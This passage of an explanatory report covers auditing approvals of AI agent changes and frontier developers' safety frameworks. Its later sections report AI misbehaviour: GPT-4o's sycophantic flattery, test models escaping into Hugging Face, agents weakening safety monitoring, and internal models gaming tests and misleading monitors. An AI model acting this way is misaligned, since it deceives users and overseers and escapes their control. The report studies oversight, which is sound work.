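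3. Test the approvers' authority. The auditor reconstructs the authority table for the day of each signature, using personnel records as well as the log. An approver must have held the role, must not have proposed the change, and must have had a recorded absence to cover if acting as a deputy.
4. Rerun the evidence. The auditor runs the stored cases through the same versions of the agent and the evaluator. An exact rule should give identical results, while a model's results should fall within the expected variation. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, the auditor can only recheck the scoring of its stored answers.
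5. Look for missing entries. The auditor compares the log with the hashes recorded at the start of each session, in both directions. A hash without a promotion record suggests an unapproved change, and a promotion that never appears in any session suggests a failed release or a false entry.

A hypothetical case in Zhao's paper shows why approvals need a record separate from the agent's log. A company claims that a person approves each external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the claim. Likewise, an invoice auditor should check signatures in the approval service rather than rely on a note in the agent's log that someone approved.

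Under Zhao's method, an auditor can find a claim about every change contradicted, supported or undecidable. One proven violation contradicts the claim. Supporting it requires evidence that the records cover every change and that every change complied. If the auditor has neither, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. A lost approval log doesn't prove that nobody approved the rule, but the company should still have to explain the loss. Zhao has not tested the method, and suggests doing so by planting known violations and then deleting some of the records.

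The auditor should also read the promotions in order. Chen and colleagues point out that a sequence of records can reveal drift that no single record shows. The invoice company might approve a $25 price tolerance in March, a tolerance for short deliveries in May and a looser duplicate check in July, each for a sensible reason. Together, these changes could let a vendor collect far more than any one approver meant to allow.

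### How many promotions to check

Checking every promotion by hand may take too long, so auditors sample. Suppose 5% of promotions have an exception, such as a missing signature. The chance that 59 randomly chosen promotions include none is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. If the auditor checks 59 and finds no exceptions, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the exception rate is below about 5%. The 3/p estimate for trial sizes comes from the same calculation, and the exact number for any rate p is:

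n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 29 promotions for a rate of 10%, 149 for 2% and 299 for 1%. The formula assumes a large number of promotions, so a company with only a few hundred could check slightly fewer.

One exception among the 59 raises the upper limit to nearly 8%. An auditor who wants to allow one exception and still conclude that the rate is below 5% should plan to check 93 promotions from the start. Adding 34 more only after finding an exception raises the risk of wrongly passing a 5% rate from 5% to about 7.5%. The auditor should also decide beforehand what counts as an exception. Including any promotion whose records are missing is safest.

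If the agent adopted 600 changes in six months, a rate below 5% could still mean that up to 29 of them lacked proper approval. If only 12 of the 600 were in tier 3, a sample of 59 would include about one of them. The auditor should therefore check all 12 and draw the 59 from the rest.

A sample from the promotion log also can't include changes that were never logged. To find those, the auditor needs the comparison in the fifth part of the audit, which software can run on every session.

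### Who should audit, and what records cannot show

The auditor should be someone who did not approve the changes, build the tests or control the gate. Internal audit is a natural choice, with help from an engineer on another team. An outside auditor makes more sense when customers or the public have to rely on the result. The six companies in the White House accord have until 31 December to hire one. Whether internal or external, the auditor should choose the sample and take the records directly from each system, because a team that prepares its own export can leave records out.

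AI can help match records, but it should not decide how strong the evidence is. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to label which of their citations rested on more than the agent's own words, and the models overstated the share by 18 to 55 percentage points. Fixed rules are better for comparing hashes and dates, and a person can investigate mismatches.

Even complete and accurate records leave important questions open. A signature doesn't show whether the head of accounts payable understood the rule or just clicked "approve". Ojewale and colleagues note that a log shows the order of events but not their causes. If vendors' bills rose after March, the tolerance may have encouraged the increase, or prices may have gone up anyway. Reviewers also can't tell from the log whether saving clerks' time was worth a possible $20,000 a month.

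The auditor therefore has to talk to people. The head of accounts payable should be able to explain, without opening the record, why the rule has a monthly limit for each vendor. The auditor should also ask the clerks how they get an urgent change through, because they may know a route that no log covers, such as pasting the same instruction into the agent's chat window every morning. The auditor can also use results from planted changes to see whether approvers notice faults.

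## How AI developers approve changes to their own models

Even if the invoice company approves every rule its agent learns, the agent can still change, because another company trains the model it runs on. One update to that model can affect every agent built on it, so the developer's approval process matters to all its customers.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which describes how the company tests its models for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and how it decides whether to go ahead with a model. The frameworks began as voluntary commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The frameworks mostly leave out smaller updates, such as a change to a chatbot's tone.

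### Anthropic's two approvers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), the company's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, which safeguards it uses, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. Colleagues, and usually some outsiders, look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report with these comments. They make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what development or release may follow.

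The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. But both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Requiring more approvers here makes sense, because a company could use this argument to excuse almost anything once a competitor has behaved recklessly. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two usual approvers, interprets the policy and so may get to decide whether the extra requirement applies.

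Anthropic employees can object to a decision but cannot veto it. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and employees can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

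The policy requires outside review of the risk assessment itself only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The trust can request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their views will usually arrive after the executives have decided.

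The policy covers an internal model if it poses significantly greater risks than models Anthropic has already reported on, either from automated research or from misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model meets this test, by which time its staff may have been using the model for weeks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment, and also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Claude may find mistakes, but its opinion should not count towards approval, because the assessment is about Claude.

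Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not implement the required safeguards. It now commits to delays only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable models. It argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. The argument has some force, but the change removed a fixed standard that an approver could have cited when refusing approval.

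### OpenAI's leadership and its advisers

OpenAI's main policy on severe risks is its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version). The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and can halt a release under terms that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in 2025.

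The advisory group uses one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, as OpenAI explained when it introduced this version. A model with "High" capability in an area such as cyberattacks must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal use but objected that it sets no level of assurance for safeguards. An approver therefore has to decide how much assurance is enough. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, which gives approvers more discretion.

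The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It commits OpenAI to justify in writing why it accepts a model's remaining risk, and to include foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Writing these down in advance gives colleagues grounds to reopen the decision later. OpenAI has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had, which is a sensible default. But the framework covers internal models only in some cases involving the risk that a model gets around oversight.

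It is unclear how much OpenAI has changed the staff behind these assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) identifies critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before general release.

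That phrase could describe several committees. The framework's February 2025 version gave examples, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, but did not specify which would decide on a given model. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* regards the latest version as an improvement overall, partly because it adds protection against insiders who might steal a model. But the paper considers the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

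Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the critical levels for AI research. The company involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves it to decide when it needs them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person | An "appropriate corporate governance body" |
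| Who advises | Internal experts and usually outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the safety case; sometimes outsiders |
| Who can object | Staff through reports; board and trust in some cases by refusing approval | Advisory group; board committee, which can halt a release | The governance body, by refusing the safety case |
| Evidence | Risk Report | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Safety case for each critical level reached |
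| Internal use | Models with significantly greater risks | Critical models, and some risks of evading oversight | Large-scale use of models that reach AI research levels |
| Published | Redacted Risk Reports and analyses of some individual models | Findings with each frontier release | Framework, and safety reports for major models |

All three companies let the approvers judge when a risk is low enough. Some discretion is unavoidable because nobody has a reliable test for many of these risks. The approvers' written reasons are therefore especially important, since outsiders cannot just compare a test score with a pass mark. Anthropic's Risk Reports may also assess several similar models together, so they are less exact than the invoice company's content-bound approvals. The White House accord adds outside auditors and the June order allows early government access, but the developer still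 makes the final decision under both.

### The GPT-4o update

Most updates come nowhere near a catastrophic threshold but can still do harm. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

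The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

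The user trial was poor evidence about sycophancy because people often like being flattered, so a more sycophantic model may do better in a trial. The new training reward also came from users' ratings, so the trial could not check it independently. The testers' reaction came from a different source and deserved more weight than its vagueness suggested. OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days while someone worked out what was bothering the testers and wrote a test for it.

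OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its account gives the evidence and reasons for the release in unusual detail but does not identify who approved the release. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it, so users had little warning.

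OpenAI then promised to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when quantitative results are good. It also promised an early testing phase for volunteers, more weight for hands-on testing, new tests for sycophancy and announcements of even subtle updates. OpenAI did add the sycophancy tests. Its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, gives scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a tester's concerns can now block a release.

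### xAI's changes to Grok's prompt

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, two harmful changes reached production without proper approval. In one case, in February 2025, users of its chatbot Grok found an instruction in the system prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation. The company removed it after users complained. Babuschkin argued that the system had worked, since anyone could see the prompt and object. But users can object only after a change has already affected Grok's answers.

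On 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, and the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI had a code review process for prompt changes by then, but its statement acknowledged that this change had circumvented the process. The statement did not name the person responsible or explain how they did it. xAI announced three remedies:

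1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change.
2. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
3. It would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI kept the first promise by opening a public repository of prompts. The other two are hard to check from outside, but another failure less than two months later gives some evidence. In July, the bot on X praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed a change to other code, which had brought a set of deprecated instructions back into use for 16 hours.

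The July failure shows that xAI's second promise was too narrow, but not that xAI broke it, because the change reached the bot through surrounding code rather than an edit to the prompt. Reviewing a prompt file will not reveal what other software adds to it, which is why the invoice company hashes what its agent has loaded. If the round-the-clock monitoring team in the third promise was in place, the problem still took 16 hours to end.

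### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and in 2026 Anthropic and an outside reviewer disagreed on that question. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It is met if, for example, the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal pace, plausibly because of automation.

Anthropic revised this threshold on 8 July, a week before the date that its August Risk Report covers. Under the revision, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The board must approve such changes and the policy lists them publicly, so the revision left a better record than most. Still, outsiders will find it hard to tell a clarification from a lower standard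 when a company changes its threshold so soon before applying it.

The evaluator METR had access to a private version of the report and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR thought the public report understated how much progress was accelerating. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

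Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, and its redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers have to take part of the disagreement on trust. The review appeared on 5 November, almost 12 weeks after the report.

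Five days later, Anthropic changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing in which the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but the policy requires outside review of a model that crosses the threshold, so a finding about future models may not trigger that review yet.

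The August report deserves credit for disclosing unflattering facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for some contractors for eleven months. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an internal model that it has no plans to release. If it published reports only when it launched models, it would have had no obvious occasion to mention that one.

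### OpenAI's pause on Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision about a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model. The company acted before it had proof, as a precautionary threshold should require.

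OpenAI had been less careful a few weeks earlier, in July, when models it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that OpenAI was not monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company that monitors only the models it expects to be dangerous will miss dangerous models that it has underestimated.

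*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company responded with new monitoring software, which samples every token (fragment of text) a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The software adds about 20% to the computing work. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also paused training for about two weeks and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which no longer suited its newest systems. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release.

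Agents can also make unapproved changes to monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News.

### The dispute over unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* puts the number of sources at more than two dozen. Some think the problems can be fixed, others want to stop training new models, and staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

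The employees have two main technical worries. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn rewards by gaming the tests or getting around restrictions. The most advanced internal models also reportedly hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes one researcher who expects models smarter than people to be able to trick people. Some employees also fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety.

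OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that restricting a model to internal use is no guarantee of safety, and that the company might delay its work or hold off even to its own disadvantage. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. One option under consideration is to offer the strongest models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

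The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these views are at companies with thousands of employees, but their concerns are relevant to every approval procedure described here. Anthropic is right about internal use, because a model inside the company may have access to the code that trains its successors and the tests that assess them. Restricting the model to staff keeps it away from outside criminals but does little to reduce the risk from that access.

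Deceptive models would also weaken the evidence that approvers rely on. If a model can recognise a test and behave well during it, the chief executive can learn much less from a good result. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers should carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers do not.
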